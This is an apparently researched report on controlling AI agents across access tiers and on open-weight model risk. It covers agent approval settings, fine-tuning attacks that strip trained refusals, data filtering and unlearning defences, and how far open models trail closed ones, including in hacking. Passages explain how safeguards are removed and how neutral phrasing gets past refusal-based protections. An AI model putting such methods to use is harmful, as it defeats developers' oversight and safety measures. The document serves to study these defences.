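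Business customers get more freedom. In OpenAI's workspace agents, actions that change something require human approval by default, but OpenAI lets an agent's builder configure this. Builders and administrators can also restrict the values an action accepts. If a firm connected a payment service, it could perhaps remove the approval step and cap each payment at £200. OpenAI would still run the agent, but the firm would have decided how much the agent could spend per payment without approval.

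**An API with tools on the developer's servers** gives the owner several ways to get the full agent. OpenAI's older ready-made connection to Gmail can search and read messages but not send them. The owner can instead attach an outside server that follows the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to other services. The payments company Stripe runs one. OpenAI has not verified these servers and warns that they can take actions in the services they connect to. By default it asks the owner to approve each call, but the owner can change that setting to "never". OpenAI would pass on the calls and could keep a record of them for 30 days, unless the owner had an agreement that it keep no data.

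Anthropic also runs agents for its customers. According to its *Claude Managed Agents overview*, customers can schedule recurring runs, and Anthropic stores each session's history on its servers until the customer deletes it. Anthropic does not offer its zero-retention arrangement for this service. It can therefore see far more of what these agents do than it could if they ran on a customer's own machine.

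Permissions are still mostly up to the customer. As Anthropic's *Permission policies* explains, built-in tools run without confirmation unless the customer changes the setting, while tools from outside servers require confirmation. Under an automatic setting, Anthropic's server assesses each call and blocks any that it rates as high-risk, and the customer cannot override the block. Anthropic's example is a command to delete a folder of reports.

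With the automatic setting, a developer can still veto individual actions at this tier. But no toolset uses it by default, so the customer has to turn it on. The setting also considers the customer's instructions, so a customer who asks for invoices to be paid may get approval for payments that the server would otherwise have blocked. It doesn't apply to custom tools, which run in the customer's own software.

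Some arrangements combine the two kinds of API. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* describes a self-hosted option in which the agent loop stays on Anthropic's computers while the tools run on the customer's. Anthropic could then stop the agent, but the customer would control the computers it acts on.

With **an API whose tools all run on the customer's machine**, the owner writes the loop and perhaps two short functions, one to send an email and one to pay an invoice. Even those functions may be unnecessary, because an agent with a browser and the right passwords can use webmail and a payment website. Anthropic publishes standard descriptions of tools for running commands and controlling a browser, and has trained Claude on thousands of successful runs that used them.

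The developer can refuse requests that include a tool it objects to, but it relies on customers to describe their tools honestly. A function described as "save a note" could really transfer money. The developer can still watch for suspicious requests and close the account. The agent will then stop when it next needs a response from the model, but this won't undo the emails and payments it has already sent. The customer could then open an account with another company and connect the same tools to a different model.

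**A fine-tuning API** also lets the owner change how the model behaves. If the model keeps stopping to ask whether a payment is correct, the owner can train it on examples in which the assistant pays without asking. The developer can inspect those examples before accepting them. In *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, Toh and Jain (2026) cite a 2023 experiment that used GPT-4's fine-tuning API to remove the protections trained into the model. They argue that a provider can detect such an attack and revoke the resulting model.

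A provider can revoke access to a model that a customer has fine-tuned, because the altered model stays on the provider's computers. Detecting weakened safeguards is less certain. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) describes research in which well-meaning users weakened a model's safeguards with apparently harmless fine-tuning, and standard tests often failed to reveal the damage. Patching is also harder, because a developer that corrects its original model must also correct or retire each customer's altered version.

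**Third-party clouds** differ in how much control they leave the developer. Anthropic offers its managed agents through Google Cloud under the label "Anthropic managed", which suggests that Anthropic keeps much the same control as on its own service. In the arrangement in the table, the cloud company runs the closed weights itself and receives the firm's requests. It can record those requests or close the account, and the developer has to rely on its contract with the cloud company for both. This may work well, since a large cloud company can be sued and has a reputation to protect, but it adds a delay and a second company's judgement. If the model is open, the cloud company can still close the account, but the account's owner can move the same weights to another host.

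**A gated download** requires the owner to apply for the weights. The developer may check the firm's identity and reject the application. If the developer approves it, it knows who received the weights but not how they are used. The owner can install them, attach the email and payment tools, and leave the agent running all night without sending the developer any requests.

Solaiman called gating downloads "unreliable as a technical mechanism", because approved users can share their login or the weights, though she added that gating still makes sharing harder. The developer could also require a time-limited licence key, as Shevlane suggested, so that a firm could not use the model after its key expired. He considered such keys less secure than cloud access. They also would not let the developer see how many invoices the agent had paid.

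**Open weights** remove the application as well. The developer does not know that the firm has the model. If the developer discovers a dangerous flaw, it can publish a corrected version, but the firm may never hear about it or may prefer the old one. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*, taking down the download page can slow a model's spread, and a safer replacement can make the harmful version obsolete sooner. Neither measure would stop an agent that the firm is already using to pay invoices.

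The owner also needs a computer that can run the model. *Beyond Release* (2025) distinguishes the release of a system from access to it, which also requires resources and depends on whether people find the system usable and useful. Ordinary computers cannot run the largest models, so the owner may have to rent hardware. The company that rents it out can end the arrangement, and the developer has no part in that decision.

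With **a stolen copy**, the developer doesn't even have a contract to enforce, because the thief never agreed to one. Its only protection is the security it had in place before the theft. If the weights were encrypted and the thief did not also get the key, the copy might be useless. Otherwise, the thief can give the model the same email and payment tools as anyone else could.

For the last three tiers, the limits on the firm's agent come from its owner and from outside companies such as banks.

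### Restrictions in licences

A developer that publishes weights can still attach conditions. Traditional software licences such as MIT and Apache mainly govern copying and redistribution and do not forbid particular applications, but some open-weight developers list prohibited uses in their licences. In principle, a licence could forbid the firm's owner from connecting the model to a bank account without human approval.

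Özcan and colleagues think that developers often have little ability to enforce such terms. They give the example of Meta, whose licence explicitly prohibited military use of its open-weight models. People allegedly used the models for Chinese military purposes anyway. This alleged breach shows how little a prohibition achieves on its own, though it does not show that a court would refuse to uphold the licence. There is little public evidence that developers have successfully enforced restrictions on use.

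Enforcing even a valid licence would be difficult. The developer would have to learn about the breach, identify the user, find a court with authority over that person, and persuade it to order something useful. Compliance with an order to delete the weights would be hard to verify. The developer may also decide that the case is not worth the money, particularly if the harm fell on somebody else.

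Licences probably influence companies that have lawyers and could lose investors or customers. A bank, for example, would be reluctant to build a product on a model whose licence forbids that use. Licences are therefore useful for reducing the total number of risky deployments, but they do little to restrain the least cautious actors, who are the least likely to read or obey the terms.

### Toh and Jain's three tiers

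Toh and Jain propose that access should narrow as a system becomes more capable, more autonomous and more dangerous if something goes wrong. Their scheme is meant to guide who may have a system, whereas they read Solaiman and Shevlane as describing the choices a developer makes when releasing one.

Tier 1, "AI for Learning", contains systems of deliberately limited capability. Anybody may use them anonymously, and developers may publish the weights. Tier 2, "AI for Exploration", is for research, business and experiments with agents. Developers might release the weights of its less capable systems under licences that restrict their use, while users of the more capable ones might have to register, prove their identity and accept monitoring. Tier 3 contains systems at or near the frontier. Only vetted organisations could use them, through a hosted service or a similar agreement, and developers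 could not publish the weights. A separate ceiling would apply to all three tiers, and nobody should build or deploy a system above it.

An assessor would score each system on capability, autonomy, the consequences of failure in its field, and a combination of its declared use and demonstrated safety. Each score points to a tier, and the system goes into the highest of them:

T = max{T_C, T_A, T_D, T_S}.

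The email-and-spending agent might score 2 for capability and 2 for consequences. But it works for long periods with authority to act outside its own computer, which is level 3 on Toh and Jain's autonomy scale of 0 to 4. They say that levels 3 and 4 push a system towards Tier 3. The agent's declared use, autonomous operation, also puts it in Tier 3. The maximum is therefore 3, so only a vetted organisation could have the agent.

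Suppose a developer offers the same model as a writing assistant with no tools. It might score 2 for capability and 1 for everything else, which would put it in Tier 2, where developers could publish the weights of less capable systems. The owner of the small firm could then download the weights, add a loop and two functions, and have the agent that the scheme reserved for vetted organisations.

Toh and Jain know that people can wrap published weights in an agent, and list this among the reasons for keeping frontier models closed, but their scoring system does not solve the problem. An assessor could score the most autonomous agent that anyone might build from a model, but then almost any model that can call tools would score highly for autonomy. They could instead score the product as the developer offers it, but outsiders can change that within an afternoon. Autonomy therefore works badly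 as a criterion for weights, though it works for a hosted agent because the host can hold it at the assessed level.

Toh and Jain consider three options for who should assign the tiers. Developers could classify their own models quickly, but nobody would have checked the result. Legislators could set legally binding thresholds, but the process would be slow and the thresholds crude. Toh and Jain prefer an independent evaluation body, such as a national AI safety institute, with an international standards body to coordinate the criteria. They would model the standards body on the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes the technical standards that computers use to communicate.

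The comparison with internet standards is weaker than it looks, because companies follow those standards largely so that their products can communicate with everyone else's. A developer can ignore an access tier without losing compatibility, and may gain users by offering what its competitors withhold. The proposed body would therefore need governments to enforce its decisions. It would also need clearer boundaries between tiers, since Toh and Jain say which kinds of test should separate them but set no cut-off scores of their own.

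The scheme is most vulnerable to a developer who stays outside it. Özcan and colleagues, who also favour a tiered approach, observe that one company can freely publish a model that another considers too dangerous to release. Toh and Jain accept that weights will leak and that some developers will publish regardless. They expect their framework to make the spread of frontier models rarer and more expensive, but they don't expect it to stop the spread.

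That is a reasonable goal, but the benefit of restricting one model depends on which other models are available. Suppose a developer keeps its model in Tier 3, logs every session and never loses a copy. If a company in another country publishes the weights of an equally capable model, the first developer keeps all its controls over its own model, but the owner of the small firm can download the other one and have it paying invoices the same day.

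## Experiments on limits trained into released weights

After a developer publishes a model's weights, the only limits that don't depend on other people's cooperation are those in the weights themselves. Users can delete a filter that ships alongside the model, but every copy of the weights carries the model's tendency to refuse certain requests and the gaps in its knowledge. Researchers can test how durable such a limit is by trying to undo it and recording how much effort that takes.

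### How developers try to limit a model from the inside

The most familiar method is to train refusals. After a model has learned from an enormous body of text in pretraining, the developer trains it on examples in which an assistant declines harmful requests. The model still keeps whatever it learned about the subjects of those requests.

Unlearning is meant to remove the knowledge itself. The developer trains the finished model further so that text on a forbidden subject no longer triggers useful activity inside the network. One version, RMU, pushes the model's internal representation of the subject towards a random pattern while keeping its representations of other subjects steady. Another, circuit breaking, redirects the activity so that it no longer resembles the original.

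In data filtering, the developer removes documents about the subject before pretraining, in the hope that the model never learns it. In tamper-resistance training, the developer repeatedly simulates an attacker fine-tuning the model for harm and adjusts the weights so that the simulated attack achieves less.

Experimenters usually measure resistance in fine-tuning steps or tokens. At each step, the training software runs a batch of examples through the model and slightly adjusts the weights. Tokens are the words and word fragments that a model processes.

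### Refusals and tamper-resistance training

Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) ran the broadest test so far in *TamperBench*, attacking 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion parameters (weights). They used nine kinds of tampering and ran 40 trials of each on every model to find the most damaging settings. They scored answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, according to how fully, specifically and convincingly the model complied. An attack counted only if the model kept at least 90% of its original score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning. Without that condition, some attacks produced a model that agreed to everything but was too damaged to be much help.

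All 21 models scored above 0.74 after the worst attack. Larger models were no more resistant in a smaller trial, where Llama-3-70B-Instruct scored 0.93 after fine-tuning on 64 harmful examples. Even fine-tuning on harmless data made models more compliant with harmful requests.

Other researchers had added defences to five of the 21 models. The most effective, a tamper-resistance method called TAR, reduced the worst score by 0.12. But the defended model scored only 0.18 on the general test before any attack, against about 0.45 for the undefended one. Most of that drop came from wrong answers, though some came from ignoring the requested answer format. Hossain and colleagues also rebuilt seven defences. Two of them left Llama models with general scores below 0.10, yet the attacked models still averaged at least 0.70 for harmfulness.

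The defences worked better against a weak attacker. When the attack was limited to 64 steps and only 2% of the data was harmful, a tuned defence called Booster cut one model's harmfulness score from 0.56 to 0.07. Such a defence might protect a business whose training data contains a few bad examples. At full strength, the attack raised the score to 0.82 or higher against every version of the defences in this comparison.

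Casper and colleagues describe a similar gap across the field in their survey of 16 open problems in managing the risks of open-weight models. Researchers who propose a defence often report that it withstands thousands or tens of thousands of examples of hostile fine-tuning. When other teams attack the same kind of defence, it usually fails within several hundred steps. One likely reason is that designers train and test their defences against a narrow set of attacks, while outsiders can try others. In *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, a talk about the survey, Casper said it was "hard to overstate just how limited the progress" had been.

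### Filtering the training data

Filtering the training data has worked much better. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch for *Deep Ignorance* (2025), each on 550 billion tokens. For some models, they first removed documents containing at least two terms from a list associated with dangerous biology. Their strongest filter removed 8.4% of the pretraining documents and 9.4% of those in a shorter final stage. A more selective version passed suspicious documents to a small classifier, which took less than 1% of the computation used to train the model.

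O'Brien and colleagues tested the models on multiple-choice questions about biology that is related to weapons but fairly harmless in itself. They found that always choosing the longest answer scored 46% on the original questions, so they dropped questions that other models could guess from the options alone. They also ran a version in which the model never saw the options side by side. The filtered models did much worse than an unfiltered one on the biology questions and about as well on unrelated subjects.

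O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned the models for about 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of the kind of text they had filtered out. The filtered models resisted this training throughout, and the team estimated that they withstood over ten times as much fine-tuning as models protected after training. Fine-tuning on unrelated Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking but did not restore the filtered knowledge.

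Ten thousand steps is still not much work. Each attack took about 17 hours on two high-end graphics chips, and O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who can run 100 steps can almost certainly run thousands. They think good training data may be the real obstacle. The makers of the biology dataset and its companion datasets reported spending over $200,000 on them, and truly dangerous material would probably be harder to assemble. Casper and colleagues say it is unclear how much the need for such data would hinder attackers.

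Two 2026 studies used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. In one, *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual medical words and phrases instead of whole documents, which preserved more of the neighbouring biology. A model trained on unfiltered text could match their largest filtered model, which had 1.8 billion parameters, on medical text with about one seven-thousandth of the computation. With document filtering, the reduction was only about 30-fold. The 7,000-fold figure measures the filtered model's lack of medical knowledge before fine-tuning, not the difficulty of adding that knowledge later. When Rathi and Radford fine-tuned their models on medicine, filtering was about ten times as robust as unlearning.

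Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, combined filtering with active suppression. At regular intervals during pretraining, they adjusted the weights to make the model worse at predicting some of the medical documents they had filtered out. They then counted how many million tokens of medical research text each model needed before it could predict such text as well as an unfiltered model:

| Parameters | Document filtering | Filtering, then unlearning | Word-level filtering | Filtering and suppression |
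|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.18 | 1.58 |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.23 | 2.09 |

For the largest model, suppression increased the amount of fine-tuning needed by a factor of 20, and this advantage grew with model size. But the 2.09 million tokens needed were still only about 0.01% of that model's pretraining data.

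Plain document filtering held for 305 million tokens in one study and failed after 0.1 million in another, probably largely because the researchers measured recovery differently. Glarou and Jaggi measured how well a model predicted medical prose, which can improve as the model picks up vocabulary and style, while O'Brien and colleagues tested for particular facts. Glarou and Jaggi also searched for the training settings that recovered the loss fastest. Neither study used a model close to the size of today's leading ones, so applying the encouraging trend with scale to those models is an extrapolation.

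Developers of biological models already filter their data. According to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), Evo 2, a genome model, was trained without the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other organisms with complex cells. Other researchers improved some of its potentially dangerous abilities by fine-tuning it on the missing genomes. They had no unfiltered Evo 2 for comparison, so they could not tell how much protection the filter had provided. The paper also describes an alternative, in which the developer concentrates the sensitive knowledge in a small part of the network and deletes that part before release. The developer could keep the complete model for trusted users.

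Filtered models can still use the removed information when it is supplied in the prompt, and more careful filtering would not fix this. O'Brien and colleagues gave their filtered models biology questions together with a scientific abstract containing the answer, and the models did well. Circuit breaking prevented this, but none of the defences worked against fine-tuning and supplied text together. A user who connects a filtered model to a search engine therefore gives it back some of the knowledge that the developer removed. O'Brien and colleagues point out that the user could have searched for the information without the model, so the model may add little. That is less reassuring when an agent searches and acts on the results with no expert involved.

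### OpenAI's attack on its own model

Before publishing gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, OpenAI tried to train it to be as dangerous as possible. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed a skilled attacker who could spend millions of dollars on computing but could not build such a model from scratch. They used OpenAI's reinforcement learning software, which rewards a model for successful attempts at a task. Training that rewarded compliance brought refusals of unsafe requests close to zero and largely preserved the model's other abilities.

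They then trained the model to do biology with a web browser, and to solve security puzzles that involve breaking into a practice system. The biology version improved substantially, but it beat OpenAI's closed model o3 on only one of four internal tests, by a single point, and remained worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures. The cybersecurity version hardly improved, and it achieved nothing on simulated computer networks without hints.

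OpenAI had judged o3 to be below "High" capability, its threshold for models that could, for example, give a novice meaningful help in making a known biological weapon. Its safety advisers concluded that the modified gpt-oss was also below the threshold, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). OpenAI had shown that it could remove the model's refusals, so its case for release depended on the model being below the threshold without them, not on any limit trained into the weights. That case would not apply to a model that reached "High", and Wallace and colleagues expected that even small open models might eventually do so.

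The other part of the case was that similar open models already existed, so one more would add little risk. Wallace and colleagues recognized the danger of relying on this argument alone, since a series of releases could each add a little risk and together reach a dangerous level.

OpenAI had also filtered gpt-oss's training data for hazardous biology and roughly halved the text from several biological datasets. This appears to have achieved little, since the model did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability for which OpenAI had not made the same cut. O'Brien and colleagues had tried to remove nearly everything on their subject, which may explain why their filtering worked better. But the comparison is loose, because the two teams used very different models and tests.

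### What developers have built in

A developer may train few limits into a model to begin with. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that in 2026 the safety nonprofit SaferAI evaluated GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's offensive-cyber or dual-use-biology tasks. Anthropic's closed model Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI could not complete the cyber test. The difference may be partly due to filters that Anthropic runs around its model, which would no longer apply if someone else obtained the weights.

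The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) got more mixed results when it ran the downloaded weights on its own servers. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the model refused most of 30 cyber requests that stated a malicious purpose, even when testers used publicly known jailbreaks. But it refused none of ten agent tasks that required turning a known software flaw into a working attack. Those tasks were not openly malicious, and a security professional might have a good reason to set them. The original gpt-oss never refused OpenAI's cyber tests either. A model that refuses requests mainly because they sound malicious offers little protection against an operator who describes each task neutrally.

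The UK AI Security Institute similarly found its tests of recent open models "largely unimpeded by safeguards". Casper and colleagues read the documentation for ten of the most downloaded model families of 2025. Six mentioned filtering or otherwise curating data for safety, in anything from a sentence or two to a dedicated section, and none mentioned training for tamper resistance. Developers may have taken measures they did not document, but outsiders cannot check.

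None of the ten mentioned releasing a model in stages either. Z.ai has since taken a similar approach with GLM-5.3, which it trained specifically to find software vulnerabilities. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company gave access only to selected security partners, in controlled environments.

### Limiting agency itself

A strategy that restrains power would need released models to be poor agents, or at least cautious ones, whatever they know about viruses. The successes with filtering don't show how to achieve this. Developers can filter out virology because a small and recognisable share of documents covers it, but using tools, planning and retrying after a failure are general skills. A model can pick them up from programming manuals, repair guides and almost any account of someone solving a problem.

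O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge but not for tendencies such as rudeness or willingness to help with harmful requests. Persistence seems closer to a tendency, though none of these studies tested it. Developers also train models to persist because customers want it. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* describes GLM-5.2 as designed for coding and long-running agentic jobs, so a version that gave up early would be a worse product.

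There seems to be little work on limiting agency in released weights. None of Casper and colleagues' 16 problems concerns it directly, and none of the experiments above tried to make a model worse at using tools or working unattended. The closest problem is how to stop a model from using harmful information that it retrieves with a tool. Solving it would restrict what an agent does with that information, but the agent could still send email, spend money and run overnight.

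A developer could try leaving tool use out of a model's training, but a tool call is only structured text, and a scaffold's author can explain the format in the prompt or teach it by fine-tuning. The fine-tuning data would be much easier to get than data on biological weapons, because it could be harmless examples of an assistant booking flights or repairing software. The difficulty of getting data, which O'Brien and colleagues hoped would slow an attacker, would therefore offer little protection.

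Developers could also train the model to ask for human approval before it takes a serious action. This would help ordinary customers who keep the default behaviour. But it would probably be no harder to remove than any other trained habit, and the results on refusals suggest that someone who wanted to remove it could.

The most direct technical way to limit an agent after release is to hold back part of the model. Casper and colleagues discuss split deployment, in which users download some layers of the network and the developer runs the rest. The developer could then stop an agent by refusing to run the remaining layers. However, constant communication between the two parts slows the model down, and attackers may be able to reconstruct the missing layers. Casper and colleagues do not count this as an open-weight release in the usual sense, because users cannot run the whole model on their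 own.

### Why a safety evaluation does not carry over

The published gpt-oss scored zero on one of OpenAI's biology tests, a set of long written questions about the stages of making a biological threat, because it refused to answer. After OpenAI trained it further, it beat the human expert baseline of about 20%. Someone who saw only the first score could have concluded that the model was harmless in this area, but that score reflected only its unwillingness to answer.

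Removing refusals is only one way a modified model can differ from the one evaluators tested. Fine-tuning can add skills, and a better scaffold can help the model use the skills it already has. Most of the failures Wallace and colleagues saw in cybersecurity were failures of general agency. The model managed its time badly, struggled with tools and abandoned promising approaches. The researchers had used fairly simple scaffolds, and noted that others had improved performance with more elaborate ones. Someone who later wrote a better scaffold or trained the model to be a better agent, even for innocent reasons, could also make it better at attacking computers.

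Evaluators can reduce the problem by attacking a model before its release, as OpenAI did. The UK AI Security Institute rates curating the training data and auditing with full access to the weights as the two most important techniques for managing open models. But the weights stay in circulation while fine-tuning methods improve, so even a thorough audit becomes less reliable over time.

When Casper and colleagues wrote their survey, gpt-oss was the only leading open-weight model they knew of whose developer had reported testing it with hostile fine-tuning before release. CAISI did not run such a test in its assessment of GLM-5.2. It left the model's trained refusals in place and measured only what users could obtain through prompts, so it described its results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model.

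## Measurements of how far open models trail closed ones

The consequences of people removing a released model's limits depend on what the model can do. The best open-weight models have nearly always been weaker than the best closed ones. Researchers usually express the difference as a capability lag, the time between a closed model reaching a level of capability and an open-weight model matching it. Estimates from 2026 range from about two to ten months. Much of this variation comes from choices about what to test and which dates to use as the start and end of the lag.

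### Computing a lag

To compute a lag, a researcher takes an open model's score on a test, finds the earliest closed model that scored at least as high, and counts the time between the two release dates.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how far Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, trailed closed models. Kimi scored 337 on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which puts models from different years on a common scale. The first closed model to reach that level was Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, on September 1, 2026. Moonshot published Kimi's weights on November 4, 64 days later.

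By December 3, Kimi K3.1 Pro was still the best open model, and Raschka gave its lag as 93 days. That figure and the 64-day figure are both correct, because closed models reached that level of capability 64 days before Kimi K3.1 Pro did and 93 days before December 3. The 93-day lag grows by a day every day until someone publishes a better open model.

Neither figure measures how far open models trail the best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 368. Nobody can compute that lag until an open model matches its score.

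The measured lag also depends on whose models are counted. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323 and came out 175 days after a closed model had reached that level. Among earlier releases, Raschka found lags of 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B, 130 days for DeepSeek-R1 and 95 days for Kimi K3.

### Estimates of general capability

No benchmark stays useful for long, because models soon answer nearly every question correctly. In 2026 the American testing centre CAISI ran a mathematics test on which every model it compared scored at least 97%. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that it is a mistake to judge all historical models by one set of benchmarks, since each benchmark belongs to a particular era.

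Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, gets around this with its Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. In October 2025 it plotted the best closed score and the best open score at each date, then measured the horizontal distance between the two lines. The average gap since January 2023 was 3.5 months, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.1 to 5.3. The gap sometimes closed, as it did for a few weeks in 2024 when Llama 3.1 405B matched the best closed model, until OpenAI released o1-mini.

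Epoch AI changed its method slightly for its next estimate. For each day from January 1 to May 28, 2026, it took the best open model available and looked for the most recent date on which the leading closed model was not significantly better. It repeatedly resampled its benchmark results at random and recalculated the scores. If the open model scored higher in at least 5% of these trials, Epoch treated it as having plausibly caught up. The average lag was four months.

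That rule is generous to open models, and the average lag rose to six months when Epoch required the open model's best estimate to be strictly higher. Kimi K2.6, for example, scored 151.6 in April 2026, while Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 five months earlier. Kimi K2.6 had caught up only if the roughly two-point difference is noise.

The vertical distance between the lines supports the longer figure. Open models averaged 8 points below the closed leaders in early 2026, and Epoch AI has found that the leading score rises by about 14 points a year. At that rate, an 8-point rise takes nearly seven months. The increase from three months to four is weak evidence that the gap widened, because the two estimates used different methods and four months is well inside the earlier estimate's confidence interval.

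CAISI uses a technique that psychologists developed for scoring examinations. It assumes that each model has a capability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and that the model completes the task with probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − δ))).

A model facing a task at its own level therefore succeeds half the time. CAISI finds the values of θ and δ that best fit the results, then rescales θ so that each 400-point increase multiplies the odds of success by ten. If one model completes a task half the time, a model 400 points stronger would complete it about 91% of the time.

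Using 15 benchmarks and 35 models, CAISI judged Z.ai's GLM-5.2, published in June 2026, about as capable as GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier. CAISI estimated a lag of about eight months for DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open Chinese model from April 2026.

### Estimates for hacking

Cybersecurity has been measured in more detail than any other dangerous skill. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published its first comparison, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, in July 2026. It covers two kinds of test. The first is a set of 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a website or working out what a compiled program does. Some need only general technical knowledge and others need ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task.

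On these tasks, GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, both released four months earlier, at every level of difficulty. DeepSeek V4 Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was released five months before it. AISI's internal tests of open models from January to September 2025 had found lags of 6 to 10 months.

For the second kind of test, AISI builds simulated computer networks that a model has to attack from start to finish without help. One of them, "The Last Ones", imitates a company network with about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that it would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. Overall it got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the leading models in hacking even when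 it was new.

AISI summarised these results as a lag of 4 to 7 months. It gave less weight to the simulated networks because it has only a few of them. It also could not tell whether a stalled model lacked the hacking skill for the next step or had lost track of a long task.

Epoch AI also has an index for cybersecurity. *Domain-specific ECI* explains that Epoch AI rates each model only on benchmarks from the chosen field, and for cybersecurity adds some that its general index leaves out. It collected about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks, mostly tests of how well a model can build an exploit, a program that takes advantage of a software flaw. The best open model in October 2026 was GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* put it level with the closed leaders of six to seven months earlier.

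Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give the scores behind that estimate. GLM-5.3 scored 160, above GPT-5.4 from March (157) and just below two April models, GPT-5.5 (162) and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview (165). By October the best closed models had reached 171. Some of the scores are based on only a few tests.

### The joint test of Kimi K3

Moonshot made Kimi K3 available as a hosted service on July 16, 2026, and promised the weights by July 27. Between those dates, the British and American institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, tested it together. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports its performance in The Last Ones and on ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University.

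Kimi K3 made ten attempts at The Last Ones, a 32-step attack, and on average reached step 17. GLM-5.2 had averaged step 11, while the most capable American models averaged 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack once. Four closed models had already completed it, and the best two did so in six and seven of ten attempts.

Kimi K3 succeeded in one of ten attempts, so its real success rate could plausibly be anywhere from below 1% to over 40%. If the real rate is 10%, an attacker who makes ten independent attempts has a 65% chance of at least one success. Failed attempts have little consequence in the simulation, which has no defenders and no penalty for setting off an alarm, but on a real company's network they might alert staff. The simulation's designers also included a route for the attacker to find, and the model starts with access to the network. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that Kimi K3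 could attack small, weakly defended businesses if somebody directed it to and gave it that initial access.

ExploitBench contains 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. A model receives a vulnerable copy and tries to build the most powerful exploit it can. It earns credit for intermediate results, such as making V8 crash. The most serious result is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the target. Kimi K3 earned 32% of the available credit, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, but never achieved arbitrary code execution. The most capable closed models achieved it on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

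A total score can therefore hide the difference that matters most to an attacker, between a program that crashes a browser and one that takes over the computer. Kimi K3 scored a third higher than GLM-5.2 on the benchmark but still could not produce a program that takes over the computer.

UK AISI and CAISI called their results preliminary. They could run only a few tests on the hosted service, so their overall estimate of Kimi K3's hacking ability rests on ExploitBench alone. They had also switched off the American models' filters to measure the most those models could do. Customers normally use them with the filters on, so the gap in what an ordinary user could obtain may have been smaller.

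Open models soon passed this level. In September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026) that GLM-5.3 could build complete exploits on its own. Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview five months earlier as the first model able to do this. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, GLM-5.3's developer, but other testers also rated the model well above earlier open models. According to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026), the security firm Irregular found that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once. This was Irregular's best result for an open model, but it still trailed the leading closed models.

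### Why the estimates disagree

| Source | Test | Open model | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | General index, 2023 to October 2025 | Best available | 3.5 |
| Epoch AI | General index, January to May 2026 | Best available | 4, or 6 under a stricter rule |
| Raschka | General index | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2 at release, 3 in December 2026 |
| CAISI | General benchmarks | GLM-5.2 | 6 |
| CAISI | General benchmarks | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8 |
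| CAISI | Hacking benchmarks | GLM-5.2 | 4 |
| AISI | Short hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 |
| AISI | Simulated networks | GLM-5.2 | Almost 7 |
| AISI | Short hacking tasks | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 5 |
| Barry | Hacking index | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7, counted to October 2026 |

**Public and private tests.** A developer can train its model on a public benchmark's questions, by accident or on purpose, or keep adjusting the model until its score improves. An analysis of about 110 results from 17 benchmarks put open models 4 to 6 months behind on public tests and 8 to 10 months behind on private ones. Epoch also thinks open models tend to do worse on private tests, and that its own index may therefore understate the gap.

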